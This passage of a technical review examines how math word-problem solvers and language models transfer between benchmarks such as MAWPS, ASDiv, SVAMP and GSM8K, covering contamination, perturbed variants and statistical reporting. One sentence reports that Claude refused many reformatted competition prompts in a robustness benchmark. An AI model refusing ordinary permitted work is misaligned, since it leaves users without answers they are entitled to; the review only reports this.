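| RoBERTa-large | 87.6 | 78.5 | 49.5 | 38.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, with exercises | 93.3 | 85.4 | 76.4 | 16.9 |

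Adding exercises reduced the gap for RoBERTa-large by 21.2 points, more than any change of solver had. Dividing the fall on SVAMP into failed transfer and difficulty, as before, helps explain why. Without exercises, the target-trained score is 29.0 points above the transfer score and 9.1 below the ASDiv-A score, so failed transfer accounts for 29.0 points of the gap and difficulty for 9.1. With exercises, failed transfer accounts for 9.0 points and difficulty for 7.9, so nearly all the improvement came from better transfer. The 29.0 points also suggest that the 21 points estimated from the 2021 scores of Patel and colleagues may understate how much a solver loses when it lacks the right training examples.

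Choosing exercises to fit the solver's mistakes accounted for only a small part of this gain. In an experiment without the first batch of problems, RoBERTa-large scored 62.9% on the transfer test with exercises based on randomly chosen problems and 65.0% with targeted ones. Targeting added 5.2 points for RoBERTa-base and 4.6 for the LSTM. The rest of the gain came from the many new problems, some of which had changed solutions. Liang and colleagues didn't test those separately from the others, so we can't say how much the changed solutions contributed.

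The 76.4% also measures transfer less clearly than earlier scores, because the exercises start from the same ASDiv-A problems as SVAMP and many change them in similar ways, making the training data more like the test. This is a fair way to improve a solver, but it may help less on a new publisher's worksheets. A more serious worry is that gpt-3.5-turbo appeared after SVAMP was public, so it may have trained on SVAMP problems and reproduced some of them as exercises. Liang and colleagues report no search for such copies. They removed about 30% of the generated problems for bad formatting but did not check whether the remaining answers were correct.

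### Different tests with the same name

RoBERTa-large without exercises scored 78.5% on SVAMP when its training data included other SVAMP problems and 49.5% when it did not. The solver design and the test problems were the same, so the 29-point difference comes entirely from the training data. That difference is far larger than the 11 points between Graph2Tree and the best ATHENA. A table that mixed the two settings would rank this solver above the version with exercises, which scored 76.4% without SVAMP training problems and 85.4% with them. Subtracting that 85.4% from 93.3% would suggest a transfer gap of 7.9 points instead of the actual 16.9.

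Kim and colleagues also grouped SVAMP problems that share a story, added one from each group to the usual training set and tested on the others. This gave 205 extra training problems and 357 test problems. With RoBERTa-base, ATHENA solved 52.5% of the test problems, DeductReasoner 42.5% and Graph2Tree 31.8%.

Graph2Tree scores 12 points lower than on the full SVAMP test, even though its training data now included a problem with the same story as each test problem. The 357 problems may be harder than the rest, but a solver trained on one example per story may also learn to give the same expression for every problem with that story. Some of the wrong predictions did match the training example's expression, more often for DeductReasoner than for ATHENA.

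## 2022–2026: Language models without a single training corpus

Every solver tested so far learned word problems from corpora that anyone could inspect. Large language models such as GPT-3 instead learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of general text, mostly from the web. They can then solve word problems when a user includes a few solved examples in the prompt, the text given to the model. These examples don't change the model's weights. Because such a model wasn't trained on a single corpus of word problems, it has no cross-validation score to compare with its score on a harder corpus.

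### Eight examples in the prompt

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 started at 73% on MAWPS, 70% on ASDiv and 66% on SVAMP, but only 16% on GSM8K. Its gap between MAWPS and SVAMP was only 7 points, compared with 44.9 for Graph2Tree.

The figures come from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight example problems and put all eight before every test problem from these corpora. One version of the examples gave only the answers, while the other also showed the working, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The review describes its figures as scores "without any further prompting", but GPT-3 saw the eight examples with their answers and no working.

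The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent. Its MAWPS score is the plain average of the four parts listed below it.

| Test | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS, average of four parts | 72.7 | 87.1 |
| – SingleOp | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| – SingleEq | 82.7 | 86.6 |
| – AddSub | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| – MultiArith | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| ASDiv | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| SVAMP | 65.7 | 68.9 |
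| GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |

Without working, GPT-3 scored only 7 points higher on MAWPS than on SVAMP, mostly because it solved just a third of the two-step problems in MultiArith, one of the four parts of MAWPS. On the other three parts it averaged 85.6%, 20 points above SVAMP. With working, MultiArith no longer pulled the MAWPS average down, and the difference between MAWPS and SVAMP grew to 18 points.

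The small difference between ASDiv and SVAMP is also hard to compare with earlier results because Wei and colleagues tested on 2,096 ASDiv problems, including many from the harder part outside ASDiv-A.

GPT-3 scored 22 points higher than Graph2Tree on SVAMP, although nobody had trained it specifically on MAWPS or ASDiv-A. But SVAMP was still clearly harder for it than most of MAWPS.

### What transfer means when the training data is unknown

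The 18-point difference mainly reflects how hard each corpus is for GPT-3, since the eight examples were the same for every corpus. We can't call it a transfer gap, because GPT-3 did not train on MAWPS in the way Graph2Tree did. Contamination may also contribute to the difference. MAWPS has been public since 2016 and SVAMP since 2021, so a model trained on web text has had more chances to see MAWPS problems.

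Contamination can widen or narrow the gap between two scores. Suppose a model would solve 80% of each of two corpora without having seen them. If it has memorized half of the first corpus and none of the second, it scores 90% and 80%, an apparent gap of 10 points. If it has memorized half of both, it scores 90% on each and appears to transfer perfectly, with the same scores as a model that can solve 90% of both without having seen them.

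The term "out of distribution" is therefore hard to apply to a model's whole training. It can still apply to fine-tuning, the last stage, in which researchers train the model further on a known set of problems. To measure how much fine-tuning on one corpus helps on another, they need the model's score on the second corpus before fine-tuning as well as after, because the model learned most of its arithmetic and English in earlier stages.

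### From hard problems to easy ones

Many researchers now fine-tune on GSM8K and use SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS as out-of-distribution tests. This reverses the usual order of training on an easier corpus and testing on a harder one. GSM8K problems need more steps, so a model can score higher on the out-of-distribution tests than on held-out GSM8K problems.

In *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026) fine-tuned small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and earns a reward for correct answers. They trained some models on GSM8K alone and others on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the scores for their new method, averaged over three training runs.

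| Model | Fine-tuned on | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Nothing | 16.9% | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 53.0% | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K and MATH | 50.9% | 75.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | Nothing | 24.7% | 61.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | GSM8K and MATH | 79.9% | 94.0% | 85.7% |

With GSM8K as the home corpus, the last model has a transfer gap of −14.1 points on ASDiv and −5.8 on SVAMP. Like Graph2Tree's near-zero gap on MAWPS, these gaps provide little evidence about transfer, because the tests are easier than the home corpus. The 8.3-point difference between ASDiv and SVAMP is more informative, because both tests are elementary and neither was in the fine-tuning data. It shows that SVAMP is still noticeably harder for models this small.

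Dwyer and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model ended with a different one. This could raise scores on SVAMP, where a common error is to do one calculation too many. A model that correctly computed 8 − 3 and then added an irrelevant 5 would still be marked correct.

Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may have little to do with mathematics. Before fine-tuning, another model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 17.6% of the competition problems but only 5.0% of ASDiv and 4.0% of SVAMP, which contain simple arithmetic problems. Its scores on these easier problems were probably low because it often failed to produce a usable answer within the limit of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). After fine-tuning it solved 89.4% of ASDiv, and part of that gain probably came from learning to answer briefly and in the expected way.

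### Was the ability there before?

*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides a better baseline because it also tests its models with a few examples in the prompt. Its method first trains a model on solutions that use variable names instead of numbers, so that the model learns the plan without the calculations. It then applies reinforcement learning on complete solutions, where confidence increases both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The method measures confidence at the calculated number the model is least certain about.

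The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, in percent. ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS are the transfer tests.

| Model and method | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 62.9 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a few examples | 77.5 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 80.5 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new method | 86.7 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 96.2 |
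| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 72.6 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a few examples | 90.1 | 90.9 | 92.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.6 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new method | 88.9 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 97.0 |

The new method raised Llama's MAWPS score by 22.8 points over its score with no examples. A few examples in the prompt raised it by 23.6 points without any training, so Llama could already solve MAWPS problems, and the new method's gain need not reflect transfer from GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new method did no better than a few examples on three of the four tests.

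Fine-tuning on hard problems can still hurt performance on easier ones. Compared with prompting with examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's score on GSM8K by 3 points but lowered its score on the easier MAWPS by 16.2 points. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned model had no examples in its prompt.

The new method scored an average of 3.86 points higher than the standard combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the five out-of-distribution tests. These include TabMWP, which requires reading tables, and GSM-Hard, which puts much larger numbers into GSM8K problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 10.8 points on TabMWP but only 0.1 on SVAMP and 0.9 on MAWPS. Because the tests differ so much, the average is a poor measure of improvement on elementary word problems.

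### SVAMP inside and outside the training data

*From Meta-Thought to Execution* is inconsistent about whether SVAMP was training data. Its description of the experiments lists both GSM8K and SVAMP as training data, and one set of results counts SVAMP as in-distribution. Another set, reported for models trained on GSM8K, counts it as out of distribution. The SVAMP scores in the two sets differ, so they probably come from different training runs.

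If so, they give us both a target-trained score and a transfer score:

| Model | SVAMP in training | SVAMP not in training | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4% | 87.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.1% | 90.6% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.5% | 93.3% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.6% | 90.9% | −0.3 |

The average difference is 1.5 points, compared with about 21 for the best solver of 2021 and 29 for RoBERTa-large without generated exercises in 2023. Training on SVAMP itself now barely helps these models.

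The target-trained scores may be too high. The usual split of SVAMP leaves 300 problems for testing, but no number of correct answers out of 300 gives 92.4%, 93.1%, 91.5% or 90.6%. All four scores are possible with the full 1,000 problems. If Wang and Zhang trained on part of SVAMP and then tested on all of it, some test problems were in the training data, and the benefit of training on SVAMP would be smaller still. SVAMP also contains faulty problems, which make small differences above 90% hard to interpret.

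### A change of name

Other researchers fine-tune on GSM8K and test on harder problems. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that restate the question before solving it. They fine-tuned models to do this with about 7,000 GSM8K problems, then tested them on MathQA and on Hendrycks-MATH, the same competition problems that Dwyer and colleagues call MATH.

They first called this a test of "out-of-domain generalization". In an appendix they replace that term with "robustness to distribution shift", because all the tests are mathematics. The new term is fairer, since they point out that the tests differ from GSM8K in difficulty, topics and format. Because all three change at once, a single score can't show which of them caused a loss.

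Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved 88% of GSM8K but 0.8% of Hendrycks-MATH. Answer format alone may explain much of this gap. In the study by Dwyer and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen2-Math-1.5B reached 59.6% on MATH problems with numerical answers. Qwen3-8B can't be that bad at mathematics, so the grading program probably rejected most of its answers because of how they were written. The base version of the model scored 1.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.0% after training to restate the question, but we can't tell whether it reasoned better or wrote its answers in a more acceptable form.

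There is also a theoretical reason to expect different results in the two directions. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that learns single steps and must combine T of them. They prove a bound of the form

error on the whole task ≤ C × k × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where Rᵢ is the average loss on step i, k is the number of tokens written per step, and C does not depend on T. If the training steps come from a different source than the test steps, the bound gains one more term per step for the mismatch.

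A model has more chances to make a mistake on longer problems, so it has fewer when it moves from GSM8K to the shorter problems in SVAMP. But the mismatch terms remain. If the training problems rarely contain an irrelevant number, the step of deciding which numbers to subtract may be unfamiliar even in a one-step problem. The theorem thus separates length from unfamiliarity, roughly as we tried to separate difficulty from failed transfer on SVAMP. It gives an upper limit on the error, so we can't use it to calculate how much length and unfamiliarity each contribute.

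### MATH10K: training on the collection and testing on its parts

A simpler problem with MATH10K, a widely used fine-tuning set, is that models trained on it can be tested on problems from the same corpora. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the set in *NeuroAda* as combining training problems from GSM8K, MAWPS, a version called MAWPS-single, and AQuA, a corpus of multiple-choice algebra problems. They test on GSM8K, AQuA, SVAMP and three parts of MAWPS: MultiArith, AddSub and SingleEq.

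NeuroAda is a method for fine-tuning a small share of a model's weights. The table compares LLaMA-7B fine-tuned this way with GPT-3.5, a much larger model that was not trained on MATH10K in this experiment.

| Test | Contained in MAWPS | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-7B with NeuroAda | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Yes | 83.8% | 96.0% | +12.2 |
| AddSub | Yes | 85.3% | 92.4% | +7.1 |
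| SingleEq | Yes | 88.1% | 94.1% | +6.0 |
| SVAMP | No | 69.9% | 53.2% | −16.7 |
| AQuA | No | 38.9% | 22.0% | −16.9 |
| GSM8K | No | 56.4% | 36.5% | −19.9 |

The small model beats the large one on exactly the three tests that MAWPS contains (MultiArith, AddSub and SingleEq) and loses by 17 to 20 points on the others. We would expect this if many of the test problems were also in the training data, but it doesn't prove that they were. The three tests are repetitive and easy, so a model could learn their patterns from similar problems without seeing the test problems. The training parts of GSM8K and AQuA are also in MATH10K, but their problems are harder and more varied, so training on them helps less.

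NeuroAda's second set of experiments follows a different group's design, which tests on MAWPS itself instead of the three parts. LLaMA-7B solved 77.7% of the MAWPS test problems, 15 to 18 points below its scores on the three parts. This version trained a twentieth as many weights, but that change lowered its GSM8K and SVAMP scores by only 4 to 6 points. The larger drop on MAWPS would make sense if the model had already seen many of the problems in the three parts but not the official MAWPS test problems. The MAWPS test problems may also be harder.

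The size of the effect depends on how many problems overlap. If a share s of a test was in the training data, and the model solves all of those problems, its accuracy on the unseen ones is

u = (score − s) / (1 − s).

If 50% of the SingleEq test problems were also in MATH10K, LLaMA-7B's score of 94.1% would imply an accuracy of about 88% on the unseen problems. If 80% were, it would imply about 71%. Comparing the text of MATH10K with that of the test sets would show the actual overlap. Until that is done for the versions used, these three scores are better read as home scores than as evidence of transfer.

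The overlap can also change which method appears best. Across all six tests, NeuroAda averaged 65.7% and the larger version of SMT, a rival method, averaged 63.4%. On the three tests outside MAWPS, SMT averaged 38.2% and NeuroAda 37.2%. That second difference is small, but NeuroAda's overall lead came entirely from tests that the training collection contains.

LLaMA3-8B scored lower on SVAMP and GSM8K when NeuroAda trained more of its weights. With the smallest version of NeuroAda, it scored 75.0% on SVAMP and 63.7% on GSM8K. With twenty times as many trained weights, it scored 60.4% and 47.8%. Zhang and colleagues chose the training settings on LLaMA-7B, an older model, so the settings may not have suited LLaMA3-8B. The larger version scored 99.7% on MultiArith, so that test alone would not have revealed the drop on the other two.

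### GSM1k: the same kind of problem, newly written

By 2024, GSM8K had become the most popular test. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies published up to the end of that year and found that 146 used GSM8K, 64 SVAMP, 24 ASDiv and 15 MAWPS. A set this popular is likely to end up in training data, so researchers began to build new versions of GSM8K.

The most direct check on contamination is to write new problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write about 1,200 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K in number of steps, size of answers and human solve rate, and kept it private so that it would not leak into training data.

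Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse on it at almost every size. The strongest models dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorized the older set. The correlation was moderate (rank correlation, r² = 0.36), so memorization of exact problems is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

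Unlike SVAMP, GSM1k estimates what a model would have scored on GSM8K if the test had stayed secret, and its writers deliberately matched GSM8K's style and difficulty. The result is closer to an uncontaminated held-out score than to a transfer score. A model with a shortcut that works throughout GSM8K could do just as well on GSM1k.

### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template yields 50 variants, giving 5,000 problems that need the same reasoning as the originals. Most models scored lower on the variants, and their accuracy varied from one set of 100 variants to another.

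Later studies found drops as well. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Study | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning with reinforcement learning | Wang and Zhang | 86.3 | 80.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new method | Wang and Zhang | 86.7 | 84.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard fine-tuning with reinforcement learning | Wang and Zhang | 87.6 | 83.1 | 4.5 |
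| Qwen2.5-7B, new method | Wang and Zhang | 88.9 | 85.3 | 3.6 |

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, report similar figures for models with eight examples in the prompt. Llama-3-8B fell from 79.0% on GSM8K to 75.3% on GSM-Symbolic, and Qwen2.5-7B from 87.0% to 81.9%. But the scores on the two tests may not be comparable. When Llama-3-8B had to answer directly, it scored 7.0% on GSM8K and 70.1% on GSM-Symbolic. The problems are too similar to explain that gap, so the models must have been able to write out their working on GSM-Symbolic but not on GSM8K. Smaller differences of the same kind may affect the paper's other results.

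The same study used versions of GSM-Symbolic with one or two added clauses, which require more steps. Llama-3-8B scored 58.5% with one extra clause and 32.0% with two. These versions mainly test difficulty, since a schoolchild would also find them harder, but they help find the problem length at which a model starts to fail.

### Could the fall on GSM-Symbolic be chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that much of the variation reported for GSM-Symbolic is what chance alone would produce. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of

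√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. Across 50 such sets, scores between 72% and 88% would be normal even for a model that doesn't care about names and numbers at all.

This calculation somewhat overstates the role of chance, because every set uses the same 100 templates. Suppose a model always solves 60 of them and solves each of the other 40 half the time. It averages 80%, but the standard error between sets is about 3.2 points. Variation that looks ordinary under the simple formula could therefore be slightly more than chance explains. But a model that solves some problems only half the time will produce a spread even if the numbers in the problems stay the same, so a spread alone is not a sign of fragile reasoning.

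The average score on GSM-Symbolic is less precise than it looks, because its 5,000 variants come from only 100 GSM8K test problems. If those 100 are harder than the rest, every model will score lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the whole of GSM8K. At an accuracy of 85%, choosing 100 problems at random gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, so most of the falls in the table could come from the choice of problems. Comparing the variants with only their own 100 originals avoids this difference in difficulty, but the original score then depends on a single attempt at each problem and is uncertain by a similar amount.

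Score drops across many models are stronger evidence than a drop in one, but weaker than they appear, because all the models were tested on the same 100 original problems. If the numbers in those problems were unusually convenient, all the models would lose points together. The direction of the result is believable, especially since GSM1k also found losses for some models, but a difference of 3 or 4 points for a single model is not enough to show that it memorized the test.

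The same paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues includes a test much closer to SVAMP. The test adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. KNOWLEDGE made the same mistake with Sally's torn baseball cards in 2017. Accuracy on the test fell by up to 65%, far more than the choice of 100 problems could explain.

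Longer irrelevant descriptions have a milder effect. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from around 93% on GSM8K to around 80% on a version padded with unnecessary context.

### Changing the numbers automatically

Larger numbers can also lower a score simply because they make the arithmetic harder. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried to avoid this by keeping the new numbers small. Their program does the following for each problem:

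1. Write the solution as a symbolic calculation.
2. Work out which numbers can change and what limits they must respect.
3. Choose new numbers within those limits and recompute the answer.
4. Edit the text to match, and discard problems that fail a series of checks.

A problem that adds a quantity to half of itself might start with 8 and have the answer 8 + 4 = 12. The new version could start with 14, which gives 14 + 7 = 21. The story and the solution method stay the same.

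The researchers tested three open models, DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B), on altered versions of problems that had been answered correctly in their original form. Accuracy fell by 12.2 to 25.8 points on GSM8K but mostly stayed near or above 98% on MAWPS and MultiArith. This suggests that the models can handle new numbers in short, regular problems but make more errors when solutions are longer.

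Testing a model only on changed versions of problems it first answered correctly exaggerates the fall in its score. Suppose a model always solves half of a 100-problem test and solves each problem in the other half 80% of the time. On the first attempt it gets 90 right. If we give it those 90 problems again, unchanged, we should expect it to solve 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82 of them, or 91%. That looks like a fall of 9 points from a perfect score, although neither the model nor the problems changed. The model's score on a second attempt at the unchanged problems would be the right baseline.

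The reported drops are larger than in this example, so selection probably doesn't explain all of them. But GSM8K problems are harder for the program to edit correctly. A new number may fit the calculation and still contradict a detail of the story, and people don't check every edited problem. The high scores on MAWPS and MultiArith show that few of the edits there can be faulty, but edits to GSM8K problems, whose solutions have up to eight steps, may be faulty more often.

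### Which models withstand a change of form

The 2026 results also differ sharply between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a demanding high-school competition, after changing only the form of the text. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and five open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

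The strongest closed models largely kept their accuracy when the prompts were altered, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. The open models' accuracy fell by as much as 54% on average across the changes, and by up to 100% on some of them.

Few of the 13 changes resemble rewording, although the results are sometimes taken to mean that frontier models withstand rewording and smaller ones don't. The changes include reversing the letters of every word, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and mixing two problems word by word. The prompt explains how to undo each change, and a person could do so with pen and paper, but ordinary worksheets don't contain such problems. The test measures whether a model can decode a text and then solve a hard problem within 32,000 tokens. An answer that reached this limit counted as wrong, so an open model could fail because it used too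 many tokens decoding.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the strongest models can cope with very strange text, but it gives little reason to think that an open model would fail if an elementary problem began with its question, the change that cut Graph2Tree's accuracy by more than half. The SVAMP scores above 90% for models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters suggest that ordinary variations now cause them little trouble.

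### Problems where the usual calculation is wrong

Strohmaier and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 287 word problems. They distinguish standard problems, which need only the right operations on the given numbers, from problematic ones, where the real situation matters. The most recent models solved the standard problems almost perfectly, including all 20 from the international PISA school tests. MAWPS, ASDiv and SVAMP are thus largely no longer useful for measuring the progress of the strongest models.

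The models still showed weaknesses on problems whose context is awkward or makes no sense. In one well-known example, Steve buys four 2.5-meter planks and wants 1-meter planks. He gets 8, not 4 × 2.5 = 10, because he can cut only two from each plank. The review concludes that language models do not make sense of word problems. The scores do not establish this, since a wrong answer to an odd question may also come from guessing what the questioner wants.

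Schoolchildren make the same guess. In a French study from 1980, first- and second-graders heard that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and had to say how old the captain is. Seventy-eight percent combined the numbers and gave an age.

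## How to report the two scores and the gap between them

A SVAMP score means little without the training data behind it, since adding other SVAMP problems to the training set raised one solver's score by 29 points. To make sense of a transfer gap, a reader has to know:

- which corpora the solver trained on for each score, and in which versions
- whether the training data contained any test problems, near copies of them or their seed problems
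- how the researchers made the folds (at random, by source, by problem type or by seed)
- whether the same trained solvers produced both scores

### One set of solvers for both scores

The usual SVAMP comparison takes its two scores from different solvers. Graph2Tree's 82.2% on ASDiv-A is the average score of five solvers trained on ASDiv-A alone, while its 43.8% on SVAMP comes from a sixth, trained on both MAWPS and ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues report no SVAMP scores for the first five, and the sixth has no held-out score on ASDiv-A because it was trained on the whole corpus.

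The mismatch probably makes the gap look too small. A solver trained on both corpora has about three times as many examples, some of them near copies of ASDiv-A problems, so it would probably score above 82.2% on held-out ASDiv-A problems. Its gap would then be larger than 38.4 points.

A cleaner procedure costs only a few more training runs:

1. Pool MAWPS and ASDiv-A, and cut the pool into five folds, keeping near copies in the same fold.
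2. In each round, train on four folds. Test the solver on the fifth fold and on all of SVAMP.
3. Subtract the SVAMP score from the score on the ASDiv-A part of the fifth fold.
4. Average the five differences, and report how much they vary.

This design would also show whether having SVAMP's seeds in the training data affects accuracy on SVAMP, which the 2021 experiments left open. Each seed is held out exactly once, so every SVAMP problem would be given to one solver that had not trained on its seed and four that had, and the two accuracies could be compared.

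Averaging over five solvers has another advantage. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, a cross-validation score estimates the average error of models fitted to many training sets of the same kind, and is a poor guide to the error of the particular model just fitted. They argue that the same holds more widely. The 82.2% is therefore best read as a score for the method of training Graph2Tree, while the 43.8% belongs to one trained solver, which may by chance be better or worse than most.

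### Points, percentages and errors

If C is the cross-validation score and T the transfer score, both in percent, there are three common ways to express the fall from 82.2 to 43.8:

- points lost: C − T = 38.4
- relative loss: (C − T) / C = 47%
- growth in errors: (100 − T) / (100 − C) = 56.2 / 17.8 ≈ 3.2 times

All three are correct, but they can rank solvers differently. The table applies them to solvers from 2021 to 2023 and to a baseline that always chooses the most common equation template.

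| Solver | ASDiv-A, % | SVAMP, % | Points lost | Relative loss | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common template | 21.2 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 45% | 1.1 times |
| Seq2Seq, from scratch | 55.5 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 56% | 1.7 times |
| Graph2Tree, RoBERTa | 82.2 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 47% | 3.2 times |
| ATHENA, RoBERTa-large | 91.0 | 54.8 | 36.2 | 40% | 5.0 times |
| GTS decoder, RoBERTa-large, with generated exercises | 93.3 | 76.4 | 16.9 | 18% | 3.5 times |

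Seq2Seq loses fewer points than Graph2Tree but a larger share of its score. ATHENA does better than Graph2Tree on both measures, but its errors grow by a larger factor. Measuring growth in errors penalizes any solver that scores very high on the corpus it was trained on. A fall from 99% to 97% triples the errors, but few teachers would notice it. Points lost are the most practical measure because we can add them up, which lets us, for example, split a gap into the part due to failed transfer and the part due to harder problems.

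A report can give the gap alongside the two scores but not in place of them, because a poor solver can have a small gap. The template rule has the smallest gap in the table but is useless as a solver, and a solver that got every problem wrong would have no gap. Anyone who chose by the gap alone would prefer the template rule to the solver trained on generated exercises, which solves 76.4% of SVAMP.

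Guessing is also easier on some tests than on others. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, allow for this by measuring how much of a simple baseline's error a system removes:

r = (p − b) / (1 − b),

where p is the system's accuracy and b the baseline's. With the template rule as the baseline, Graph2Tree removes 77% of the error on ASDiv-A and 36% on SVAMP. The fall is now 41 points instead of 38.4, because the template rule also does worse on SVAMP. The correction is small here, but it would matter more if one test consisted almost entirely of subtraction.

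### Effective robustness

Since weak solvers have less to lose, we could ask how a solver's transfer score compares with what others with the same home score achieve. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for programs that recognize objects in photographs. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

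where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the changed test, and β the accuracy on the changed test that we would expect from acc₁. They fitted β to 78 ordinary models. On one new set of photographs the fit was almost perfect, so a model above the curve had clearly done something unusual.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ from modifying a model to make it more robust. On a test with neighboring video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for one common design, this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. Those models had moved above the curve partly because they had become less accurate on the standard test.

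For SVAMP we have far fewer solvers to fit. Patel and colleagues report eight pairs of scores: Seq2Seq, GTS, Graph2Tree and a Transformer (the network design behind most language models), each with and without RoBERTa. The Transformer's scores were 52.1% on ASDiv-A and 18.4% on SVAMP from scratch, and 77.7% and 38.9% with RoBERTa. A straight line fits the eight pairs well:

expected SVAMP score = 0.754 × ASDiv-A score − 19.9.

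So does a line through the log-odds of the scores, the scale that Taori and colleagues use. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the fit is

log-odds on SVAMP = 0.775 × log-odds on ASDiv-A − 1.447.

Each line explains about 95% of the variation on its own scale. They give very different verdicts on later solvers.

| Solver | SVAMP, % | Expected from straight line | Effective robustness | Expected from log-odds | Effective robustness |
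|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATHENA, RoBERTa-large | 54.8 | 48.7 | +6.1 | 58.6 | −3.8 |
| GTS decoder, RoBERTa-large, with exercises | 76.4 | 50.5 | +25.9 | 64.5 | +11.9 |

ATHENA transfers better than expected by one baseline and worse by the other. The eight pairs can't show which baseline is right at ATHENA's ASDiv-A score of 91%, because their own scores run only from 52% to 82%. The log-odds baseline is more plausible, since the straight line predicts a score of −4% for the template rule. But the eight pairs come from one research group and include only four designs, so they are weak evidence for any curve. Taori and colleagues also left models trained on much more data out of their baseline. If we counted RoBERTa's pretraining as extra data and left out the pairs that use it, four pairs would remain.

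The solver trained on generated exercises is well above both baseline lines, so its improvement in transfer does not depend on which one is used. For smaller differences, effective robustness on SVAMP is not yet worth reporting.

### Error bars for related problems

Patel and colleagues give no error bars. Many later researchers leave them out too, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software package for calculating them. If SVAMP's 1,000 problems were independent, Graph2Tree's score would have a standard error of 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 43.8 ± 3.1.

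The problems are not independent, because about ten of them come from each seed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula from the social sciences for such groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of problems, sᵢ is 1 if the solver gets problem i right and 0 if not, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different problems from the same seed. When a solver tends to get both problems in a pair right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

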